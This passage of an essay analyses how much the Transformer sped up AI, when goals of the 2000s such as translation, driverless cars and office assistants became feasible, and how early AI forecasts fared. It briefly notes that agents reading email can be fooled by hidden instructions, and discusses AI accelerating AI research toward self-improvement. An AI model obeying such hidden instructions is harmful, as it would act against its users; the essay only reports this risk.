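Researchers still disagree about how many layers need full attention. In January 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released a model with full attention in only one of every eight layers, but it returned to full attention in every layer for its next main model that October. Its engineers said that the hybrid had done worse at multi-step reasoning, and that this weakness had appeared only at larger scale. This suggests that without the Transformer, purely recurrent models could have improved a great deal but would have struggled with tasks such as finding one function in a large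 program. Adding attention would have been an obvious remedy, since machine translation systems already used it.

### What the later designs borrowed

The recurrent successors are weaker evidence for Christiano's view than they look, because their inventors could copy from the Transformer. For Mamba, Gu and Dao used GPT-3's model sizes and training settings from later Transformers. Like the Transformer, both Mamba and xLSTM stack many similar blocks with residual connections and normalisation. Their inventors also knew what loss a Transformer could reach, so they could keep adjusting a new design until it matched.

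A sound method can look hopeless with the wrong training settings. Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer trained with the older rule that Adam replaced was nearly impossible to scale up once each batch had more than 128 texts. They also cite a later study that almost closed the gap between the two rules by choosing the right settings. Someone who tried the Transformer with the older rule for a week in 2017 might have given up on it.

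The later researchers also knew that larger models were worth paying for. Without GPT-3, a team that wanted thousands of GPUs for a recurrent network would have had to rely on extrapolation. That might have worked, since Hestness and colleagues had published regular scaling curves for LSTMs in 2017. But the team could have used those curves to predict only a lower error, not that a model would learn new tasks from a few examples.

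Quasi-recurrent networks came before the Transformer, and the convolutional translation models of 2016 and 2017 were also developed without it. Together with the work on attention within sentences, they gave researchers at least three ways to make better use of their graphics processors. At least one of the three would probably have succeeded.

### A rough estimate of the delay

None of the works above estimates how much later language models would have arrived without the Transformer. The calculation here is new and very rough. It starts from the LSTM's handicap as Gundlach and colleagues estimate it, 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at that of 2023, and from the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute. If developers had kept using LSTMs and budgets had grown just as fast, the delay would have been the time needed for compute to grow by the missing factor:

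delay in years = ln(missing factor) ÷ ln(4.1)

For 77, this gives 4.34 ÷ 1.41, or about 3.1 years, and for 352, it gives 5.86 ÷ 1.41, or about 4.2 years. A model that predicts text as well as a typical well-known model of 2023 would then have arrived in 2027.

The delay depends on the logarithm of the missing factor, so even a large change in the factor changes the delay much less. If the whole range of uncertainty that Gundlach and colleagues give for 2023 applies to the switch from LSTMs, the factor could be between about 50 and 3,800, and the delay would be between 2.8 and 5.8 years. Gwern calculated a much smaller factor, 6.4, from a study of speech recognition, which would mean a delay of 1.3 years. He considered that factor a lower bound because the task was too easy to bring out the difference.

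These figures measure the number of operations, not the time they take. If LSTMs had kept the chips only a third as busy as Transformers did, that would have added another 0.8 years.

Investment matters far more. To match what a Transformer achieved with $10 million, a company would have had to spend $3.5 billion on an LSTM at a factor of 352, and in 2020 nobody would have paid that for a language model. Slower spending would have delayed progress twice over, since developers would have needed longer to reach the budgets of 2023 as well as the extra factor of 352. Between 2017 and 2023 compute grew about 4,750-fold at the historical rate, so an LSTM would have needed about 1.7 million times the compute of 2017:

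| Growth in compute per year from 2017 | LSTMs match the models of 2023 in | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold, as in reality | 2027 | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 2030 | 7 years |
| 2-fold | 2037 | 15 years |
| 1.4-fold, from Moore's law alone | 2058 | 35 years |

The last row is close to Gwern's scenario, in which investors lose interest and researchers wait decades for better chips. He was probably right that the older LSTMs could not have attracted the spending of the 2020s. But the table is based on the assumption that nobody finds a better design in all that time, which Christiano rejected.

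A substitute would have shortened the delay even if it had been worse than the Transformer. One that needed five times as much compute would have delayed progress by about 1.1 years at the historical rate of compute growth. If another group had published something equally good two years later, developers could have adopted it immediately and used better chips than those of 2017, but they would still have had to learn how to train it at scale. OpenAI took three years to get from the Transformer to GPT-3, and the same work starting in 2019 would have produced an equivalent model in about 2022.

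Several groups were already close in 2017, so a delay of one to three years seems most likely. The delay could have been longer if the first large models had disappointed their backers before anyone found the better design.

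## When did the practical goals of the 2000s become feasible, and why?

A delay of one to three years in language models would have mattered a lot for some goals of the 2000s and little for others. Speech recognition and translation worked well before anyone used the Transformer for them, and other problems held back driverless cars. Programs that understand everyday language, act as a personal assistant or help to build better AI came later, with large language models.

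### Speech recognition

In 2002 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a programme called EARS to produce usable transcripts of broadcasts and telephone calls. Researchers measured progress by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between strangers, the rate had been above 40% in the mid-1990s. By 2004 the best systems had cut it to about 15%, but progress then slowed for several years.

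Those systems cut the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long. A statistical model scored how well each slice matched each possible speech sound, and an n-gram model helped to choose between sentences that sounded alike. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu used a deep neural network for the scoring and kept most of the rest. After training on 309 hours of calls, their system had an error rate of 18.5% on one test, against 27.4% for the older kind of model. The older kind needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. (Both rates are above 15% because the record systems of 2004 combined several models and went over each recording more than once, while Seide and his colleagues compared simpler versions.)

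On this test, using the network helped about as much as having six times as much data. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had used neural networks in speech recognisers in much the same way around 1990, but their networks were far smaller. The larger ones became practical only with graphics processors.

In October 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, a standard test of transcribing phone calls, the same as the professional transcribers it had tested. IBM then measured human transcribers more carefully and got 5.1%, which Microsoft matched in August 2017. Microsoft achieved both results by combining LSTMs with convolutional networks, without a Transformer. OpenAI later trained Whisper, a Transformer released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and it coped much better with accents and background noise than systems trained on a single dataset.

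### Machine translation

DARPA's GALE programme, which started in 2005, aimed eventually to translate Arabic and Chinese with 95% accuracy. Its evaluators counted how many edits a person needed to make to correct a translation. In 2006 Google opened its statistical translator to the public. It could give readers the gist of a web page but was often too inaccurate for other uses.

The neural system that replaced it in 2016 used LSTMs with attention. Wu and colleagues at Google asked people who spoke both languages to rate translations from 0 to 6:

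| | Old system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |

The raters saw isolated sentences, so they could miss some kinds of error. Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so a translator may need the previous sentence to choose between "he" and "she". In 2018 Microsoft announced that a system based on the Transformer had matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then gave the same translations to professional translators. When judging accuracy one sentence at a time, the translators had no clear preference for the human version, but they preferred it when they read whole articles.

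When machine translation became feasible depends on how good it had to be. Useful translation of single sentences arrived in 2016 without the Transformer, but the systems that later came close to professionals on whole documents were nearly all Transformers. Google already had huge collections of translated text, so data was not its main obstacle. It lacked the computing power to train large networks on that text and, until 2014, the attention mechanism.

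### Driverless cars

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose self-driving vehicle could finish a 142-mile desert course fastest. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

Chips had hardly improved in those eighteen months, so the difference was mostly engineering. Stanley's lasers could measure the ground only a short distance ahead. Its software learned what the ground that the lasers had found to be flat looked like to the camera, and searched for similar-looking ground farther away. The car could then drive faster because it detected hazards earlier.

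The desert courses had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. DARPA's third contest, in 2007, added other cars on the streets of a closed air base, and six vehicles finished. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did not open driverless rides to the public until October 2020, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix. That was 13 years after a contest that had made a taxi service seem only a few years away. By September 2026 Waymo served 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it gave 1,528,823 rides that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The service works, but nearly half the miles its cars drove in California were without a passenger.

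A race car has to succeed once, and a taxi has to avoid rare disasters for years. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much driving it would take to prove that a driverless car is safe. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is

P = e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n)

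A company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that would take twelve and a half years. Companies can learn sooner from less serious crashes, which are much more common, but even good demonstrations covered too few miles to show that the cars were safe.

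Trust is also easy to lose. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

Deep networks did matter, because a car in a city has to recognise cyclists and road workers from camera and laser data, and such recognition improved greatly after AlexNet. The Transformer was probably not essential to the first service. Waymo has published attention-based models that predict what other drivers will do, but most came out around 2020 or later, and outsiders can't tell how much the cars relied on them.

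### Common sense in language

From 2005, an annual contest tested whether programs could tell whether one sentence followed from another. Random guessing would score 50%, and most of the first entrants scored between 50% and 60%. Meanwhile, Cyc's staff were still writing down common sense by hand.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed a cleaner test in 2010, the Winograd Schema Challenge. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A program has to determine whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets only one of the two sentences right, so simple rules of that kind fail the test. Such pairs are hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that Ernest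 Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. Six programs tried 60 problems taken from books and other published writing, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge, but their makers had supplied only the facts needed for the examples already published, so they did no better than chance on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first result above chance on the original sentences came only in 2018, with a score of 57.1%.

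Then language models made most of this work unnecessary. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google filled in the pronoun both ways and checked which version their models found more probable. A good model should find "because the trophy is too large" likelier than "because the suitcase is too large". Nobody had to write down anything about trophies. Scores on 273 of the sentences rose quickly:

| Date | System | Correct |
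|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's group of LSTM language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, a Transformer, without special training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | A Transformer with further training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A Transformer trained on over 40,000 similar problems | 90.1% |
| | People | about 95% |

The first row bears on whether the Transformer was needed. LSTMs were already clearly above chance, and GPT-2, which had a different design and was also trained on more and different text, beat them by only seven points. The largest jump came from a better-trained Transformer and tens of thousands of practice problems. LSTMs might have scored higher with the same training, but by then nobody seems to have thought it worth trying.

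In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that the challenge would attract clever tricks that solved it without any understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two people behind the challenge, concluded that he was right. About 14% of the sentences could be solved by association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. A program can guess that "it" is the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees. Some test sentences had probably also appeared in the web text that the models learned from. When other researchers corrected for such problems, scores fell considerably.

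Their criticism of the test has held up better than their view of the technology. In 2022 they could point to language models that often gave nonsensical answers. By 2026 such models were completing software tasks that take a person more than a day, and it is hard to see how they could do that without filling in a great deal that their instructions leave out. The ability the test was supposed to measure came some years after programs passed it in 2019, though there is no agreed date.

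### An assistant that learns

DARPA's Perceptive Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme paid for the most ambitious office assistant of the decade. SRI International, a research institute in California, led its main project, CALO ("Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes"), from May 2003 to 2008. About 300 researchers from some 25 universities and companies took part, and the usual estimate of the cost is $150 million.

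CALO was supposed to manage email, calendars, documents and meetings, and to improve through daily use without programmers' help. Its parts shared a hand-built catalogue of concepts such as "person", "project" and "meeting". One part suggested meeting times and learned to give less weight to Friday afternoons, for example, if the user kept rejecting them. Another part transcribed meetings and tried to identify what people had promised to do.

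Some of the learning worked. In tests of RADAR, a smaller PAL project at Carnegie Mellon, volunteers had to read many emails and rearrange a conference after a building became unavailable. They did better with a version of RADAR that had learned than with one that hadn't. But each skill needed its own learning method and examples. CALO could learn when someone liked to meet but still fail to understand an email explaining why next week would be different.

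Siri grew out of CALO and became a product by attempting much less. SRI set up the company in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. The original app had hand-built models of a few subjects, such as restaurants, films and taxis. It picked out the cuisine, location and time from a request like "an Italian place near here tonight" and passed them to a booking service. It kept little of the learning that had been the point of CALO. Speech recognition was good enough for a product by then, but software still couldn't understand language in general.

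Assistants closer to what DARPA wanted arrived around 2025, when AI companies began to sell agents that could use a browser, read files and carry out tasks with many steps. These agents learn about their users differently from CALO. The model's weights usually stay the same, and the agent saves notes about the user to read again later. Notes are enough because the model's training has already covered what meetings are and why people move them.

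More computing power alone would not have made CALO work, because it had no general method for understanding what people wrote. The Transformer probably mattered more for assistants than for speech or translation, because an assistant has to find one detail in months of correspondence, which is hard without attention in at least some layers. Assistants are also still hard to trust, because an attacker can fool an agent that reads email by hiding instructions in a message.

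### AI that improves AI

The seed AI of 2000 was supposed to rewrite its own code. In 2026, people use one model to write software, run experiments and find faults for the next one. A language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, so Claude can't become much more intelligent by editing a few lines of the program that runs it. It can speed up work on its successor, but somebody still has to train that successor on many chips.

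The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

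METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the index, the pace without help from AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

The factor of two is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because METR had to let Anthropic redact most of it. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

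Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain. METR researcher Kwa argued that if the code is as good as before, merging eight times as much still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026).

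These numbers can be reconciled because the slow parts of a job limit how much the whole job speeds up. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster and doesn't change the rest. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast. The company speeds up even less, because its experiments still have to wait for chips. At Anthropic, human review of all the new code has already become a bottleneck.

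Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each Claude model on making a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

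Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but on this evidence people at their best still choose better. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summed up METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

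Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the decision rests on what the company expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was unsure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. The extrapolation also assumes that choosing research directions will be as easy to automate as writing code was.

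### What the goals were waiting for

| Goal | Early attempt | Working system | Was the Transformer needed? | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | EARS, 2002 | 2016: LSTMs and convolutional networks about level with transcribers | No | Computing power |
| Translation | GALE, 2005 | 2016: Google's LSTMs with attention | Not for single sentences | Computing power and attention |
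| Driverless cars | DARPA races, 2004–2007 | 2020: public rides without a driver, using deep networks, lasers and maps | Probably not | Engineering and trust |
| Common sense in language | Sentence contests, from 2005 | 2019: language models pass the Winograd test | For the high scores, or something that scales as well | Computing power, web text and architecture |
| Assistant that learns | CALO, 2003 | About 2025: language-model agents | Probably, or a hybrid with attention | A general method for language, then trust |
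| AI that improves AI | Singularity Institute, 2000 | 2026, in part: agents directed by researchers | Probably, or a hybrid with attention | Models able to write software and run experiments |

The goals with a narrow task and a clear score became feasible first. Researchers could work toward them by improving one part of an existing system at a time, and better chips and more data helped directly. The last part of the work on self-driving cars was slow because mistakes were so dangerous, and a better language model would not have helped much with that.

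The other three goals became feasible only once a program could handle almost any text. That required data from the web, a great deal of computing power and a design that kept improving as budgets grew. Agents also required further training in using tools and finishing tasks. The same kind of model achieved all three goals, so they amount to little more than one success.

Six cases can't show how often the ambitions of the 2000s were achieved or how long they usually take. All six are well known partly because they produced results, although the last is incomplete. A table that included unmet goals from the same decade, such as a robot that can do the housework in any home, would have more empty cells.

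## How accurate were forecasts made before the Transformer?

Forecasts from before 2017 also help judge whether the ambitions of the 2000s were premature, because many forecasters gave both a date and a reason. Some extrapolated the falling price of computing to estimate when a machine could match the brain. Others thought computers were already fast enough but AI lacked an essential idea, and nobody could predict when that idea would be found.

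### Moravec and the retina

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was trying to make a robot see. His laboratory's computer did about a million operations a second and needed hours to match the views from two cameras. He concluded that AI needed more computing power and tried to estimate how much more.

He started with the retina because programmers had already written software that did roughly the same job. The calculation in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, goes like this:

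1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it has to run 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's power was equivalent to about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly be able to use a thirtieth of his brain's power for chess. The check is weak because a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

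The answer also depends on how one scales up. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the number of neurons instead of volume and got 10¹³. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of brain cells and got 10¹⁶. But exponential growth makes such errors less serious. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold error, or ten doublings, moves the date by 20 years. Moravec called this "a mere 20 years", but his 1988 forecast looked only 40 years ahead.

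He revised the forecast several times, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004):

| Made in | Operations per second | When a computer could match the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with a few billion dollars |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
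| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | In the 2020s, in cheap machines |

The hardware predicted in the 1988 forecast arrived early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a system that cost about $6 million and measured its speed at over 10¹³ operations a second. In 2017 a video game graphics card costing about $700 reached that speed, and by 2025 one costing about $2,000 reached 10¹⁴. Graphics cards get near these speeds only on calculations that suit them, such as those in neural networks.

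### Thirty years at the same speed

Moravec also argued in 1998 that AI had made little progress, even as computers improved greatly, because AI researchers had not had the better computers. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. Funding fell and the number of research groups rose, so each group bought a cheaper machine instead of a faster one. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive on roads.

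Chess was an exception that supports his case. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI seemed stuck.

Hanson objected that chess, speech and vision were the fields researchers already knew to be short of computing power. Many had avoided them for that reason and chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster machines would not necessarily help with. Another critic, Włodzisław Duch, listed problems that speed alone would not solve, including the common sense that Cyc's staff were writing down by hand. Moravec replied that intelligence needed a great deal of computing and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and that computing determined the pace of progress.

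He has turned out to be mostly right about language. Programs did lack knowledge, but networks could learn it from text people had already written once computers were fast enough.

Moravec underestimated how much people would spend on AI. He did not expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Yet in the same paper he explained why the investment might pay. Large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from big collections of examples and pass the result on to any number of copies. AI companies now work much like this, and they spend far more than $20 million because so many customers use the copies.

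### Did Moravec predict AI by 2010?

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, when Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain. Several readers objected. Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading, since the sentence in *Mind Children* gives dates only for the computing power. He took Moravec to expect AI itself somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Gwern argued that Moravec thought the real research could begin only once hardware was cheap. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by 2038.

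Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have improved his argument between 1988 and 1998, after a decade had made the 2010 date look less likely. Neither the passages readers quoted from the 1988 book nor Moravec's own summary of it supports that. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) says that *Mind Children* predicted "humanlike performance" in $10,000 computers forty years ahead, in 2028. So 2010 is wrong, but the summary also suggests that Moravec was forecasting more than hardware.

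His 1998 writings are harder to assess because they give different dates, and anyone judging his accuracy can choose the one that supports their argument. In the preface he expects humanlike competence in forty years, in the paper he expects the hardware in the 2020s, and in his replies to critics he looks forward to "AI around 2020".

Yudkowsky's main criticism of Moravec's forecast applies whatever year Moravec predicted. He argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec had a graph only for the first.

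### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in typed conversation. In 2002, he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that this would happen by 2029. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ operations a second as a cautious estimate of the brain's computing capacity and expected the software to come from studying the brain in ever finer detail.

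The date looks good so far. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests, although the bet requires two-hour interviews. But hardly any of the software came from brain scans.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, forecast the arrival of roughly human-level AI as a probability distribution. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the mean, and 2018 to 2036 as the 90% range. Legg started by extrapolating the speed of the fastest supercomputers, which he expected to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. A supercomputer reached the first figure in 2022. The second looks out of reach before 2030 on the same test, though AI data centres with 100,000 GPUs already exceed it in the less precise arithmetic that neural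 networks use.

Legg wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms. He guessed that within ten years researchers would have powerful models that could generate sequences and do the work of the brain's cortex, and that they would combine these with reinforcement learning.

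GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and companies now train language models further by reinforcement learning, so this was a good description of what was coming. But the candidate methods he named, such as the deep belief networks of Hinton's group, were not the ones that worked. At the end of 2011 he added that within eight years he expected a "proto-AGI", a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, which chatted, captioned pictures and controlled a robot arm, came out in 2022, about two and a half years late.

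The middle of Legg's forecast has hardly moved since, but he soon allowed a greater chance of a late arrival. In 2009 his range left only about a 5% chance that human-level AI would come after 2036, while in a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. His target has also become clearer, and perhaps easier to reach. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now means an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would include inventing scientific theories, to take three to six years more.

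In September 2026 Shane Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and said it was premature to announce that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. In 2009 he joked that sceptics would deny human-level AI when it came.

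### The missing ideas

John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. Moravec recalls that McCarthy used to say human-level AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, and that existing computers were adequate. In *Basic Questions*, McCarthy wrote that he thought even "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if people had known how to program them.

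No method discovered since comes close to supporting this. A 1970s computer doing a million operations a second would need about 50 minutes to produce one token with GPT-2 and about 32 million years to train it. With Karpathy's 2026 methods, training would still take over a million years. A far more efficient program may exist, but nobody has found it. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that a view like McCarthy's could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

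McCarthy was right that good ideas were missing in the 2000s, but he expected them to come from logic. In 1978 he wrote that championship chess "without excessive computation" would need new ideas. That may well have been true, but Deep Blue won through heavy computation, examining 200 million positions a second.

Minsky built a neural network in the early 1950s and then dropped the approach. In 2001 he blamed the lack of intelligent machines on researchers who worked on neural networks and simulated evolution while neglecting common sense. Programs later acquired much of their common sense through neural networks.

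McCarthy and Minsky both spoke at the Dartmouth workshop's fiftieth-anniversary meeting in July 2006. *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006) reported that McCarthy admitted AI had been "a lot harder to develop than was anticipated". He thought human-level AI was likely by 2056, but not assured. Minsky wanted a few bright researchers to pursue their own ideas instead of their supervisors'. Kurzweil repeated his forecast, and many in the audience disagreed. Simon Osindero described the deep networks he was building with Hinton.

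Someone at the meeting also polled the participants on when computers would "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of those who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen, which leaves 18% for any date up to 2056. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* warns that nobody knows how many people answered and that many were probably students. Some may also have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, in which case "never" is a philosophical position that no progress in AI could disprove.

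### Scores as of December 2026

| Forecast | Date | Mechanism | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Hardware early; humanlike AI by 2028 still open | Right about training on big machines; wrong that robots would lead the way | Right that AI lacked computing power; vague about software |
| Kurzweil | 2029 looks plausible | Mostly wrong: little came from brain scans | Same strength and weakness as Moravec |
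| Legg | 2028 looks plausible | Close in outline, wrong on the particular methods | Best of the group: treated computing as a way to find algorithms |
| McCarthy | "Likely" by 2056, probably too cautious | Wrong so far: logic | Right about missing ideas, apparently wrong about hardware |
| Minsky | None | Wrong so far: rejected neural networks | Right that common sense was a central problem |
| 2006 poll | Probably far too late, depending on the wording | None given | None given |

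Moravec's mistaken forecast about robots conflicted with his own account of which human abilities computers would match first. He compared those abilities to a landscape that a rising flood of computing would slowly cover, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and movement and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. AI has since reached advanced mathematics before housework, as that account implied. Yet he also planned four generations of robots, with the mental powers of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, so that humanlike reasoning would come last.

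### Did it matter that nobody foresaw the Transformer?

None of these forecasters described anything much like the Transformer, but this barely affected the accuracy of their dates. Without the Transformer, progress would probably have taken one to three years longer, a small error in a range as wide as Legg's 18 years.

Legg and Moravec both assumed that somebody would find a good enough method soon after computers became fast enough. Legg argued that faster machines make the search easier. Moravec compared discovery to a lottery in which more researchers trying things means more tickets. The history of the Transformer fits both arguments, since most of its parts appeared within a few years of researchers adopting graphics processors.

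Learning does more than the design to explain why nothing happened in 2010. A computer just fast enough to run a mind needs twenty years to give it twenty years of experience. At Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second, that takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which BlueGene/L would have needed seven years to perform. A machine 1,000 times as fast as the brain, like those in his imagined factory, would need about a week. In 2018, Summit became the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test. This calculation is new and rough, and the closeness of that date to GPT-2's may be partly luck. Training GPT-3 took about five times as many operations as this estimate, and GPT-3 still fell well short of a twenty-year-old.

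Computing power would have grown just as it did even if no one had found a suitable method. Moravec's forecast for robots failed in this way. He expected "universal" robots with a lizard's sense of space by 2010. Computers of roughly the power he had in mind were available by then, but the robots were not, and there is still no general household robot.

### Hits, misses and dates still to come

People remember Legg and Kurzweil partly because their dates now look good. A fair assessment of early forecasts would also include the Singularity Institute's target of 2010 and Moravec's first two forecasts, although Moravec's depended on spending that never happened. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. The predicted dates were spread so widely that at least one was bound to be close.

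Surveys are a better check, because they include people whose answers nobody remembers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists these medians, among others:

| Year of survey | People asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 | 2022 |
| 2005 | 26 | 2085 |
| 2009 | 21, at a conference on general AI | 2040 |
| 2012–2013 | Four groups of experts, combined | 2040 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. The surveys asked different questions, so their dates are only roughly comparable. But the surveys of the 2000s and early 2010s gave clearly later dates than Kurzweil or Legg, which suggests that the two were not just repeating common opinion. In 2016, a year before the Transformer, 352 AI researchers were surveyed. Their forecasts had AI writing high-school essays in 2026 and producing publishable mathematical research after the middle of the century.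 ChatGPT was writing such essays by 2022.

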